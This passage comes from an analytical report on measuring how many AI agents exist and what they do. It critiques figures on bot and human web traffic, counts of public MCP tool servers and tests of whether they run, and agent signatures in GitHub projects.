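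The HTML figure better measures who opens web pages, while the lower figure is closer to measuring who generates the load. Neither covers the whole internet. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that the HTML figure leaves out activities such as streaming, gaming and email. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at the company, says a Google feature that serves stored copies of pages probably lowers the human count.

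Comparing a share of all requests with a share of HTML requests can make bot traffic appear to grow much faster than it did. FlowingData's *bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) said that bots had made up 30% of web traffic only nine months earlier, and asked whether they would reach 90% the following year. The 30% matches the bot share of all requests, but the new figure was a share of HTML requests. The bot share of all requests rose by about five percentage points, from 29.4% in September 2025 to 34.8% in June 2026.

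flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* correctly objects that Prince left out the all-traffic figure on his own dashboard, which shows people still making about two thirds of requests. The blog also accuses him of lying to promote a product that charges crawlers for access, but the traffic data can't show whether that is true. Its claim that search crawlers outnumber every other type of bot two to one fits Belson's figures for 2025 but was outdated by the third quarter of 2026, when TechnologyChecker put search crawlers at 26% of bot traffic and AI crawlers at 22%.

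Prince was cautious about the date. He called the data "a bit messy", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) reported his view that the crossing had happened sometime in the previous few months, and that the bot share had been as high as 62% within a single week. Weiss had already reported a bot majority in HTML requests for the first quarter. The French company Thales, which uses a different measure, dates the crossing to 2023.

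Traffic classifications also change over time. In Cloudflare's data, bots' daily share of all requests rose from about 33% at the start of September 2026 to nearly 40% in the last week of the month. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it sorts traffic, because so many new bots would be unlikely to arrive that fast. In August, Cloudflare had retired its category for AI assistants, so anyone following that series now has to reconstruct it from other categories.

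### How "bots" became "agents"

Prince's announcement already mixed the terms "bot" and "agent". Tom's Hardware's *bots have now passed human traffic online* (2026) reproduces his post, which describes "agentic traffic growing so fast that bots have now passed human traffic". The figure counts all bots, and Prince mentions agents only to explain its growth.

Coverage soon dropped the distinction. SiliconANGLE put AI agents in the lead in its headline and attributed 57.4% of all web traffic to "agentic bots", omitting the restriction to HTML. It then described these bots as systems that search the web when someone asks a chatbot a question, which makes them fetchers. Leong (2026) wrote in *AI Bots Are Now Dominating Internet Traffic Over Humans* that AI agents had officially overtaken humans as the primary users of the internet. Shrivastava was more careful, noting that Cloudflare's figure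 includes many forms of automation.

Cloudflare's wording changed in the same way. Weiss and colleagues write that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold" and support this in the same sentence with the fact that more than half of traffic is "non-human". Search crawlers, price scrapers and programs that check whether a website is working would all count towards that threshold.

*The Great Divergence* reports that agents, meaning bots that browse, fill in forms and carry out tasks, made up 0.16% of verified bot traffic in the first quarter of 2026. The report is not on Cloudflare's official site, but its figure for all bots, 30.5% of traffic, agrees with the monthly values that TechnologyChecker retrieved for the same quarter. Verified bots are only some of all bots, so these agents made at most 0.16% of 30.5% of all requests, or about one in 2,000. Unrecognised agents would add to this,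 but they would have to outnumber the recognised ones by several hundred to one before agents alone could approach half of the traffic.

### Growth of 7,851%

HUMAN Security's most quoted finding is that traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew by 7,851% in a year, to 79.5 times its earlier level. By December 2025, agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which also includes crawlers and fetchers but excludes all older kinds of bot.

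To find where agents started, it is tempting to divide 1.7% by 79.5, which gives 0.02%. But AI-driven traffic as a whole also grew, by 187% from January to December, or a factor of 2.87. The starting share is therefore

1.7% × 2.87 / 79.5 ≈ 0.06%

The table applies HUMAN Security's growth rates to an imaginary site that had 10,000 AI-driven requests in January.

| Type of visitor | Requests in January | Growth | Requests in December | Share in December |
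|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 9,000 | 136% | 21,240 | 74% |
| Fetchers ("AI scrapers") | 1,000 | 597% | 6,970 | 24% |
| Agents and agentic browsers | about 6 | 7,851% | about 490 | 1.7% |

Agent traffic grew fastest by far, but it added fewer than 500 requests, compared with more than 12,000 for training crawlers. Its growth rate is high mainly because several of the best-known products, including ChatGPT Agent and the Comet browser, came out during the year. HUMAN Security warns that agent traffic started from a very low base.

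The calculation assumes that the agents' growth was also measured from January to December, although the report only describes it as "year over year". If the growth was instead measured from all of 2024 to all of 2025, the base is still tiny. Crawlers and scrapers accounted for 99.4% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, which leaves 0.6% for agents. Dividing that by 79.5 gives agent traffic for 2024 that is less than a ten-thousandth of AI-driven traffic in 2025.

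### One buyer and 5,000 visits

Even a perfect count of agent requests would not show how many agents there are, because one agent can make thousands of requests. SiliconANGLE gives the example of a person shopping for shoes, who looks at four or five websites before buying, while a chatbot might search up to 5,000 for the same purchase.

Suppose that everyone who shops online visits 5 sites, except for those who send an agent to 5,000, and that each visit is one request. If x is the share of shoppers who send an agent, the agents' share of requests is

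5,000x / (5,000x + 5(1 − x))

This equals 57.5% when x is only 0.14%, or one shopper in 740. That result depends heavily on the 5,000, which is an illustration, not a measurement. Sandi Besen, a research engineer quoted by IBM, estimates that a research agent runs around 20 searches to answer a single question. With 20 visits in place of 5,000, a quarter of all shoppers would have to use agents to produce the same 57.5%, almost 190 times as many.

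Changes in traffic over time are just as ambiguous. If a developer improves its agent so that it finds the right shoes in half as many visits, the agent's traffic falls by half even if its number of users stays the same. Refusals also distort the count, because blocked requests are still counted. According to TechnologyChecker, the share of crawler requests that ended in an error, such as a refusal or a missing page, rose from 14% in July 2025 to 36% a year later. A crawler that tries again after each refusal would raise the bot share of traffic without reading any more pages.

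Regional traffic figures have a similar problem, because they show where a bot runs, which may be far from the person using it. SiliconANGLE reports that bots generate 68.6% of web traffic from North America, while people still generate more traffic than bots in Asia. Belson found that Amazon's and Google's cloud services alone send a quarter of the world's bot traffic, and an agent that works for someone in Jakarta may well run in a data centre in Virginia.

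### Why the firms disagree

The firms' headline figures come from different customers and mostly measure different things. HUMAN Security used data from a subset of its roughly 1,200 customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). The data company 51Degrees analysed more than 3 billion website visits (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). Imperva, a security company owned by Thales, includes requests from apps and other software as well as web pages.

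| Firm | What the figure measures | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, via Digital Applied | Bots as a share of HTML requests | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare, via TechnologyChecker | Bots as a share of all requests | June 2026 | 34.8% |
| Cloudflare, via Weiss | Agents as a share of verified bot traffic | January to March 2026 | 0.16% |
| HUMAN Security | Agents as a share of AI-driven traffic | December 2025 | 1.7% |
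| Akamai | Growth of AI bot traffic | Since tracking began, to the end of 2025 | Over 300% |
| Fastly, via Shrivastava | Growth of AI bot requests | January to May 2026 | About 30% |
| 51Degrees, via Benjamin | AI bots, without Googlebot, as a share of web sessions | 12 months to May 2026 | 13% |
| Imperva, via Digital Applied | Bots as a share of all web traffic, with app and software requests | 2025 | 53% |

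Only two of the eight figures are about agents, and they are closer than they look because they are shares of different totals. In Weiss's data, agents made up 0.16% of verified bot traffic, while AI crawlers and AI search bots together made up 25%. Agents were therefore about 0.6% of the AI traffic, compared with HUMAN Security's 1.7% for December and 0.6% for 2025 as a whole. Some difference is to be expected, because more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic HUMAN Security sees goes to shops, media and travel sites, where people are likely to send agents.

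Akamai observed that agent traffic had fallen in nearly every industry since the Cyber Week sales of late 2025, but HUMAN Security reports that it kept rising in early 2026. Akamai attributes the decline to many shops not publishing details precise enough for an agent to complete a purchase. A simpler explanation is that people buy less after the holidays, though that wouldn't explain the decline outside retail. Without a breakdown by product and customer, an outsider can't tell which firm's sites better represent the web as a whole.

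Estimates differ even more on each company's share of the traffic. HUMAN Security attributes about 69% of AI-driven traffic to OpenAI. 51Degrees finds that OpenAI's bots account for 0.09% of all web sessions, which is less than 1% of AI bot sessions, and ranks Amazon's crawler first. The gap may come partly from the units, since a session can contain many requests, and partly from the different lists of bots. But a gap this large also suggests that the two firms monitor very different sets of websites, and that neither result should be taken to represent the web in general.

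The measured share of bot traffic also depends on where requests are counted. Infrastructure firms keep copies of popular pages and use them to answer many requests, which then never reach the customer's own server. Fastly says that fewer than 9% of human requests need to reach that server, compared with more than 51% of bot requests. Benjamin cites an earlier Fastly estimate that 49% of web traffic is automated. On these figures, bots would account for at least 84% of the requests in the server's own log, even though they make up only about half of the traffic Fastly sees.

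Some published numbers also need checking before anyone reuses them. Benjamin describes a 62.5% increase in AI bot traffic, but that is the rise in its share of sessions, from 8% to 13%. It equals the growth in volume only if total sessions stayed constant. Akamai reports that AI bot traffic rose by 185 million requests a day across all customers, to 1.42 times its earlier level, and by 203 million among the top 20 customers, to 1.25 times. These figures imply that the top 20 started with about 810 million requests a day and all customers together with only 440 million, which is impossible. They would be consistent if the two multipliers were swapped.

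### Agents that never visit a website

Many agents do work that doesn't appear in website traffic. The insurer's claims-sorting agent reads files on the company's own network, and an agent that renames photographs works on one computer. HubSpot Breeze mainly acts on a customer's internal databases, according to Staufer and colleagues. These agents may contact a model provider over the internet, but they don't open web pages, so they could run without adding any visits to an agent category.

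Other agents do contact outside companies, but they use APIs, interfaces through which one program sends commands to another, instead of the pages made for people. Osmonbekov reports that agents send 70% of the commands that the payments company Stripe receives for access to data through an API. At Alpaca, a brokerage that works through APIs, the agents' share of monthly calls rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in the first quarter of 2026. An infrastructure firm may carry such requests, but it has less behaviour to judge them by because they involve no pages or forms. If agents keep moving from websites to APIs, agent traffic on web pages could fall while the number of agents rises.

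Traffic data also shows little about how closely users supervise their agents. HUMAN Security found that 77% of agent traffic in 2025 went to product and search pages, 8.8% to account pages and 2.3% to checkout pages. It interprets the checkout traffic as purchases without direct human involvement. But Staufer and colleagues document that ChatGPT Agent asks its user for approval at the checkout. The shop receives the same order whether the user studied the basket, clicked "yes" without looking or was never asked, so a site can't tell an L4 agent from an L5 agent by its requests.

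The companies that publish these figures also sell products for dealing with automated traffic. Cloudflare offers tools to block AI crawlers and a marketplace where publishers can charge for their content. HUMAN Security sells a product for monitoring agents, and Akamai sells protection against bots. TollBit, which publishes *State of the Bots* (2026), sells a paywall for bots and agents. The report's four main sections cover scraping, referrals and ignored crawling rules, and none is devoted to agents. Each of these companies benefits if website owners believe that automated visitors are numerous and hard to manage. This incentive is a reason to distrust their choice of headlines more than their data, since Cloudflare's dashboard and HUMAN Security's report also include the small numbers that put the large ones in perspective.

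Despite these faults, the firms can record what automated visitors do at millions of websites, day by day, without asking the people who run them, which catalogues and surveys can't do. If an update caused ChatGPT Agent to order the same wrong item from thousands of shops, the firms would see the surge in its signed requests within hours, long before anyone could survey managers about it.

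## Counting the tool servers that agents connect to

Developers publish many of the tools that agents use in places where anyone can count them. The main standard for connecting tools to a language model is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that offers tools under this standard is called an MCP server. A calendar server, for example, might have one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them. Many servers are small programs that run on the user's own laptop, while others run on a remote computer and have a web address.

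When someone opens an assistant that supports MCP, the assistant connects to each server in its settings, requests a list of tools, and passes the list to the language model. If the user wants to move a dentist's appointment, the model picks a calendar tool and supplies the new date. The assistant then runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The same server works with any assistant that supports the protocol, so programmers have good reason to share the servers they write. Researchers can count these shared servers without access to anyone's logs.

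Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, has made the most detailed of these counts. He argues that tools are a useful proxy because they determine what an agent can do, and because public servers appear early. For instance, a programmer put an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub in December 2024, before Anthropic added calendar tools to Claude in April 2025 and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT that August.

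### How the Institute's study collected its tools

Stein began with 73,338 possible servers. Most came from a GitHub search for projects that had at least one star and used the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README file. Others came from Smithery, a directory of servers. Stein also checked coverage against two well-known lists. Every server in the final dataset that appeared on those lists also appeared in the other sources. This suggests good coverage of prominent servers, but it doesn't test coverage of obscure ones, which such lists leave out.

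Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each remaining README and decide whether the project was a server or only documentation and links. The README also had to describe specific tools. About a quarter of the candidates passed, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or roughly nine tools per server. Stein did not start the servers to check whether they worked.

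By this count, the number of public tools grew 36-fold, from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. The starting figure is a reconstruction, because Stein dated each server by its creation but read the READMEs of older servers only once, on 1 October 2025. A server that had two tools in January and twelve by October therefore counts as twelve tools in January, which makes the growth look slower than it was. The count also omits servers that were deleted before Stein searched, which has the opposite effect.

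To estimate use, Stein looked up monthly downloads on npm and PyPI, the sites where programmers usually get JavaScript and Python software. Only 3,854 of the servers, a fifth, had matching download data. Their monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million over the same thirteen months. Servers that companies publish for their own services, such as PayPal's and GitHub's, have only 5% of the tools in the dataset but 58% of all downloads (45 million of 78 million), so the number of tools in a category is a poor guide to how much people use it.

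### The shift towards action

Stein sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read information, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planning tools, process information. Action tools change something outside the model, such as a file, a bank balance or a web form. This classification is the most important one for counting the systems that act, because an agent with only perception tools can't send an email, however little supervision it has.

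Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools, and people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing its answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on the type of tool, 78% on the kind of work it supports, and 72% on whether it is general-purpose, like a web browser, or tied to one service. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.7 for the type of tool but only about 0.3 for the other two. Kappa is low for the kind of work because two thirds of all tools are for software and IT, so people who answer "software" whenever they are unsure will often agree by chance.

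Weighted by downloads, the share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (The Institute's blog post on Stein's study gives the starting share as 24%, but the trend is the same.) Servers that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright, drove much of the increase. Without the weighting, only 36% of published tools are action tools, and 51% are perception tools.

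Stein's weighting counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, which is a strong assumption. If people install a search server with a single perception tool 1,000 times, and a browser server with one perception tool and nine action tools 100 times, this method gives 2,000 tool uses. Of these, 900, or 45%, are actions, even though 91% of the installations included no action tool. The published share therefore depends partly on how finely the developers of popular servers divide their functions into separate tools.

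The download figures also depend on very few servers. The top 13 on npm account for 79% of downloads there, and the top 13 on PyPI account for 43%. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few of them could affect the results. In a repeat of the study, checking those 26 by hand would improve the accuracy of the download figures more than labelling another thousand random tools.

### Payments and places

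Financial regulators are particularly interested in tools that move money. Stein's paper reports 47 servers with payment functions in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The blog post gives 46 and "over 1,200", but its series ends a month earlier, which probably explains most of the difference.

Stein's text describes the 1,578 payment servers as able to execute payments, but the chart caption covers servers with "any tools for payments". The scale he used to sort them ranges from viewing invoices to sending money directly, so some of them may be unable to make payments. The number of payment servers grew 34-fold while the number of all tools grew 36-fold, so payments may not have become a larger part of what agents can do.

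Software and IT tools make up 67% of all tools, and servers that mainly offer them receive 90% of downloads. Business and finance tools make up 18%. The blog post gives that figure as 14%, but in the paper 14% is the business and finance share of servers.

The geographical figures come from a much smaller sample. PyPI records the network addresses of some downloads, and Stein had this information for 528 servers with action tools, up to October 2025. About half of their downloads came from the United States, roughly 20% from Western Europe and 5% from China. Elsewhere the paper gives the US share as 57% and the Chinese share as 11%. The 11% covers all types of tool, which may explain that difference, but I can't find an explanation for the 57%. Stein notes that PyPI mainly serves Western programmers. The network address also shows only where the downloading machine is, so an agent that works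 for someone in Lagos from a data centre in Ohio would count as American.

### Eight thousand servers or sixty-seven thousand

Other researchers have reached very different totals. In the summer of 2025, Li and Gao (*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, 2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries. A few weeks later, Guo, Hao and colleagues (*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, 2025) found only 8,401 valid projects in six online markets. Of these, 8,060 were servers and the rest were applications that connect to servers.

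An official MCP registry has since developed alongside these markets. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, and Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, each took a census of it in the summer of 2026.

| Source | What was counted | Date | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Listings in six registries, including npm | June to July 2025 | 67,057 |
| Guo and colleagues | Distinct servers in six markets | July to September 2025 | 16,950 |
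| Guo and colleagues | The same, without low-value entries | July to September 2025 | 8,060 |
| Stein | Starred servers with described tools, from GitHub and Smithery | To February 2026 | 19,388 |
| Afsar | Official registry | 14 July 2026 | 16,548 |
| Kraishan | Official registry | August 2026 | 21,643 |
| Afsar | Official registry | 22 August 2026 | 24,135 |

Duplicates explain much of the gap between the two studies from 2025. Four of the registries that Li and Gao used are only indexes of projects hosted mostly on GitHub, and they account for 52,539 of the entries. Li and Gao note that some of the links lead to the same project, but they don't describe removing duplicates across registries. Guo and colleagues did remove them, which reduced 47,426 listings across six markets to 16,950 distinct servers, or 2.8 listings per server. If Li and Gao's registries overlapped to the same degree,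 their total would fall to about 24,000.

That is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different sets of markets. The overlap in Guo and colleagues' own data is also unclear. They report in one place that 32% of projects appear in more than one market and in another that 42% do. Neither figure is high enough to explain 2.8 listings per server, so some markets presumably list the same project several times.

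Guo and colleagues then discarded 52% of the distinct servers as empty placeholders, unmodified copies of other projects, templates or abandoned work. They checked 500 entries by hand and found that their detection of invalid servers was 93.5% accurate. They also flagged projects with fewer than five source files, although a valid server can fit in a single file.

They report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, although one of their rules excludes any project unchanged for twelve months. MCP was also less than ten months old when they finished collecting data, so a project inactive for over a year was last changed before the protocol existed and can't support it. Either the dates are wrong or the 8,060 "valid" servers include many projects that aren't MCP servers.

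The three totals for the official registry are much easier to reconcile. The registry gained about 195 servers a day between Afsar's two censuses, and at that pace it would have reached Kraishan's total of 21,643 around 9 August. Kraishan gives no exact day for the count but places it in August, so growth alone can explain the difference. Counting records instead of servers would give a far higher total, because the registry keeps a separate record for each version of a server. Kraishan found 72,606 records, including 1,159 for a single server.

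Stein's count of 19,388 is close to the registry totals only by coincidence. He left out the official registry because in February 2026 it was about a tenth the size of Smithery. His requirement of at least one star would also exclude a third of the official registry today, since Kraishan found 7,156 servers there with no stars.

### Starting 400 servers

All these totals are counts of software descriptions. Afsar tested how much of the software runs. He drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 active ones in the August census that users install from npm and run on their own computers. He launched each server once, without supplying passwords or keys or making repairs, and checked whether it completed the opening exchange of messages that MCP requires.

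| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and answered | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package no longer available | 2 | 0.5% |

Because the draw was random, its sampling error is easy to calculate. The 95% margin for the share that started is

1.96 × √(0.4875 × 0.5125 / 400) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. It shrinks to 4.8 points after a small correction for having drawn more than a twentieth of the whole list. Between 44% and 54% of the 7,258 servers would therefore start under the same conditions, which is about 3,540 servers, give or take 350.

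The 48.8% can't be applied to all 24,135 servers in the registry, because 16,877 of them had no chance of being sampled. Half of the registry's servers run only on remote computers and can fail for different reasons, such as an owner who stops paying for hosting. Others are distributed through PyPI or as ready-made containers. If all 16,877 excluded servers worked, 85% of the registry would work, and if none did, 15% would. The sample can't narrow that range.

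Even within the frame, 48.8% is a low estimate of the share of servers that are usable. Some failures may have been temporary. The 53 servers that needed credentials may work for someone with an account, and counting them as usable raises the share to 62%. Servers for banks, shops and email providers are likely to need credentials, so excluding servers that do would leave out some of the most important tools.

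Afsar had earlier run the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, a mix of reference examples and popular community projects, and 16 of them (66.7%) started. He treats the 17.9-point gap between the two results as a measure of how much hand-picking raises the share that start. It is plausible that hand-picking raises it, but 24 servers are too few to measure by how much, since even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

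MCPZoo, a collection of servers that Chen and colleagues assembled for security research, takes selection further. According to Afsar, they used a system of AI agents to repair servers until they ran, and got 37,288 usable servers out of 64,611, or 58%. Repairing servers makes sense for studying as many as possible, but the 58% measures how many can be made to run with effort, whereas Afsar's figure is closer to what a user finds after installing a server without repairing it.

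### Entries that change under the same name

Tools are harder to count than servers because the official registry doesn't list them. Researchers have to use other sources, such as code, READMEs or running servers, and the choice affects the count. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tools from the source code of 4,238 projects, an average of 16 per project. Afsar queried the 195 running servers and found 2,766 tools, an average of 14 per server, though the median was only 8 and one server had 300. Stein's average from READMEs was 9. The studies covered different sets of servers, but developers may well have left some tools out of their READMEs.

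What a server offers can also change after someone classifies it. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web addresses, and 40.6% had made at least one such change without altering the identifiers that other software uses to recognise them. An overlapping 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of those moves are probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's assistant can distinguish a change of hosting company from a takeover by an attacker.

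These percentages leave out every server with a single version, though. The 4,547 servers that changed are only 21% of the whole registry. Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports a similar share from repeated snapshots, with about 19% of entries changed after 89 days. Compounding the daily rate of change would predict 73%, almost four times as many. That prediction is too high because a small group of servers keeps changing.

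Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes catches only about 10% of those whose descriptions change next, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*. About half of the changes affect new servers, which have no history to rank. Missed changes hardly matter for a simple total, but they do for a count of payment tools, because a server that could only display invoices in March may be able to pay them by June. Stein read each server's description once and didn't track later changes.

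Labels from the servers would make updating easier. For example, MCP lets a server mark each tool as read-only or destructive, which would replace some of the guesswork about action tools. But 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample have no such labels, and each server there labels either all of its tools or none.

### From servers back to agents

The number of tool servers does not show how many agents use them. A server may never have been tried by anyone but its author, a popular one may be connected to a million agents, and a single agent may use fifty servers. Coding agents now help write many new servers, so publishing one takes little effort and the total can rise without any increase in use.

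Downloads are closer to use, but they count installations. The hypothetical insurer from earlier, which runs 90,000 agent sessions a month, would generate 90,000 downloads a month if each session installed the same server on a fresh virtual machine, but only one if its IT department kept a private copy. Fewer than 160 such firms installing the server afresh for every session could produce all 14 million monthly downloads in Stein's data. Li and Gao describe a common setting that fetches the latest version of a server from npm whenever the server starts, which could add to the total even when nobody installs anything new.

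Many agents don't appear in this data. A user who switches on a ready-made connector in Claude's settings downloads nothing, and neither does one who connects to a remote server. The number of remote-only servers grew by 70% between Afsar's two censuses, compared with 26% for servers that users can only install locally, so download counts may cover a shrinking share of the field. Coding assistants also come with their own tools for reading files and running commands, and companies write private tools that they never publish. Stein therefore treats his tool count as a lower bound on what agents can do, and uses downloads to follow trends rather than to estimate how often agents act. He suspects that downloads mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

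The data is even less informative about supervision because, according to Stein, autonomy lies in how an agent is configured. Li and Gao examined four applications that connect to MCP servers, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, and found that they ask the user to confirm each tool call by default. The applications also have an "auto-run" mode that skips this confirmation for all tools or only for chosen ones. A browser server counts as one download whether its user approves every click or leaves the agent alone overnight. The rise of action tools to 65% of downloads therefore shows that more agents could change things, but not how many do so without asking the user.

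Stein argues that regulators need to know what agents could do before they can ask sensible questions about what agents are doing. He therefore recommends the method for early scanning, followed by surveys, interviews and providers' usage data. If a server for moving cryptocurrency suddenly becomes popular, for example, a central bank could ask the firms it supervises whether they use it, months before a routine survey would cover it.

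This early warning works best for narrow tools. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but a browser tool might be used to order groceries or file a tax return. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data. He expects the method to stop working if agents begin to write their own tools as they need them. For now, he suggests also tracking "skills", which are published instructions for combining an agent's tools to do a particular job. These would show what people want a browser-controlling agent to do.

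## Counting agents through public code and self-hosted installations

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. Its users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the number of skills on ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of 2026, and that most of the skills listed in June dated from just two months. By the end of the study, new listings and work on OpenClaw's core code had fallen from their spring peaks.

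These figures don't show whether fewer OpenClaw agents were running by the summer. An agent can keep working after its developers stop changing the code, and uninstalling it leaves no record in the registry. People who build or host their own agents also leave traces that researchers have counted in public code, on machines that anyone can reach over the internet, and in accounts on websites meant for agents.

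### Stars, forks and framework downloads

GitHub's popularity figures are the easiest to collect. Besides stars, GitHub shows a project's forks and dependents. A fork is a copy of the project under someone else's account, often made to try out a change. A dependent is another project that lists this one as software it needs. Many developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code for things like memory and tool calls, so a framework's dependents and downloads can look like a count of agents.

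All four figures measure interest in building agents. A student following a tutorial may star a framework, fork the example, download the framework three times and publish a project that depends on it, then never run the agent again. The hypothetical insurer, whose programmers work in private repositories and install the framework from an internal copy, may run 600 instances without adding to any of the figures. Counts of stars and dependents are also slow to fall, because few people remove a star when they lose interest and abandoned projects stay on the list of dependents.

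Researchers often use stars to decide which repositories to study, and this can distort their results. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) collected 932,791 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by five coding agents. Only 33,596 of them (3.6%) were in repositories with more than 100 stars.

Counting only popular projects also changes which agents seem important. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes an earlier release of the same dataset, with 456,535 pull requests. GitHub's Copilot agent wrote 3.6% of them, but its share was 20.5% in repositories with at least 500 stars.

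### Signatures in public code

Coding agents provide better evidence of use than stars do, because many of them sign their work. Programmers save changes to a project as commits, each with an author and a short message, and an agent can add its name there. Stein searched the repositories of his MCP servers for four kinds of evidence:

- Trailers: a line at the end of a commit message or pull request that names an agent as co-author. Claude Code adds one by default.
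- Configuration files: files such as CLAUDE.md, which hold standing instructions for an agent that works on the project.
- Bot accounts: commits or pull requests from an account that belongs to an agent, such as Devin's.
- Mentions: the name of an AI tool in a commit message or pull request, such as "@codex".

Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if he found at least one piece of evidence from its repository's first 30 days. He set that limit to avoid including servers whose developers adopted an agent later. He found AI assistance in 28% of the servers, and the share among new servers rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code accounted for 69% of the servers with AI assistance. People who write tools for agents are probably more eager to use agents than most programmers, so the 62% shouldn't be applied to software in general.

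Stein also tried to find out how much AI assistance his method misses. He took 197 repositories and ran their README files through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 85 of them, Stein's method flagged 55, and 24 were on both lists. His method therefore caught 28% of the repositories with AI-written READMEs, which seems to show that it misses most AI assistance. But it also flagged 28% of all 197 repositories. If the two tests had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be

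85 × 55 / 197 ≈ 24

which is what Stein found. The check therefore can't show how many AI-assisted servers he missed. He points out himself that the two tests measure different things, since a developer can ask a chatbot for a README and write the code alone. The check also shows how much the method relies on mentions, which appeared in 37 of the 55 repositories. Stein considers mentions the likeliest source of false positives, because some tools' names are also common words.

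### How many projects use coding agents

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for traces of 63 coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects. They excluded forks and required at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and activity in the previous three months. These filters limit the sample to maintained software of a reasonable size and leave out most weekend experiments. The sample covers fewer than one in a thousand of GitHub's hundreds of millions of projects.

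On 21 February 2026, 15,467 of the projects had configuration files for agents or listed such files as ones to keep out of the repository. Another 12,951 had neither, but had commits or pull requests with an agent's signature. Together these make up 22.2% of the sample, the study's conservative estimate.

The high estimate corrects for missing signatures. Among the projects with evidence of configuration files, only 61% also had visible agent commits. If signatures reveal the same share of agent users among the other projects, the true number there is

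12,951 / 0.61 ≈ 21,200

and the total rises to 28.7% of the sample. This is the correction for coverage from the first section, with c = 0.61. The real coverage could be lower, because a developer who keeps configuration files out of sight may also switch off signatures. It could also be higher, because some of the 39% without agent commits may have added a configuration file and then never used the agent.

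Robbes and colleagues also checked for false positives. Two of them examined each of about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests that the method had flagged. They judged 8 commits and 1 pull request to be clear false positives, and about 4% of the files and 5% of the commits to be borderline. However, they drew these samples from projects with both configuration files and agent commits, which make up at most a third of the 28,418 adopters. Mistakes are probably more common in projects where one signed commit is the only evidence, so the error rate for the whole set could be higher.

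Adoption has grown quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same group, put it at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. The follow-up study by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, repeated the measurement in April 2026 and found 26% to 33%. Some growth is inevitable with this method because a project with a single signed commit since January 2025 is permanently counted as an adopter, even if its developer stopped using the agent a week later.

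How much projects use agents varies widely. In the February data, 19% of the projects with visible configuration files had an agent's signature on more than a fifth of their commits since adoption, while 35% had no agent-signed commits.

The follow-up also examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found adoption of 72% to 76%. Robbes and colleagues warn that their selection rules may favour projects that use agents when the projects are so young. A person who programs in the evenings may need a year to make 100 commits, while someone with several agents might make that many in a week. The result therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of all new projects use agents.

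### What the signatures leave out

Developers can easily remove an agent's signature. Claude Code has a setting that turns it off. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, doesn't sign its commits and is mainly visible through its pull requests. Some developers review an agent's changes and commit them under their own names. Maintainers can also merge a pull request as one commit, which may hide the agent's signature.

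Robbes and colleagues suspect that agents wrote many of the commits in newer projects that carry no agent's signature. The median commit without such a signature adds 29 lines of code in these projects, compared with 10 in older ones. They think it implausible that people suddenly started to write almost three times as much per commit.

The kind of trace also affects which agent seems to dominate. *AIDev* identifies agents through bot accounts, labels on pull requests and commit data. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in *AIDev*'s popular repositories and Claude Code 1.4%. In Stein's data, Claude Code accounts for 69% of AI-assisted servers and Codex for 6%. The dates explain some of this difference, because *AIDev*'s data end on 1 August 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). But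 Codex works mainly through pull requests, while Claude Code signs individual commits, so a dataset of pull requests will overrepresent Codex.

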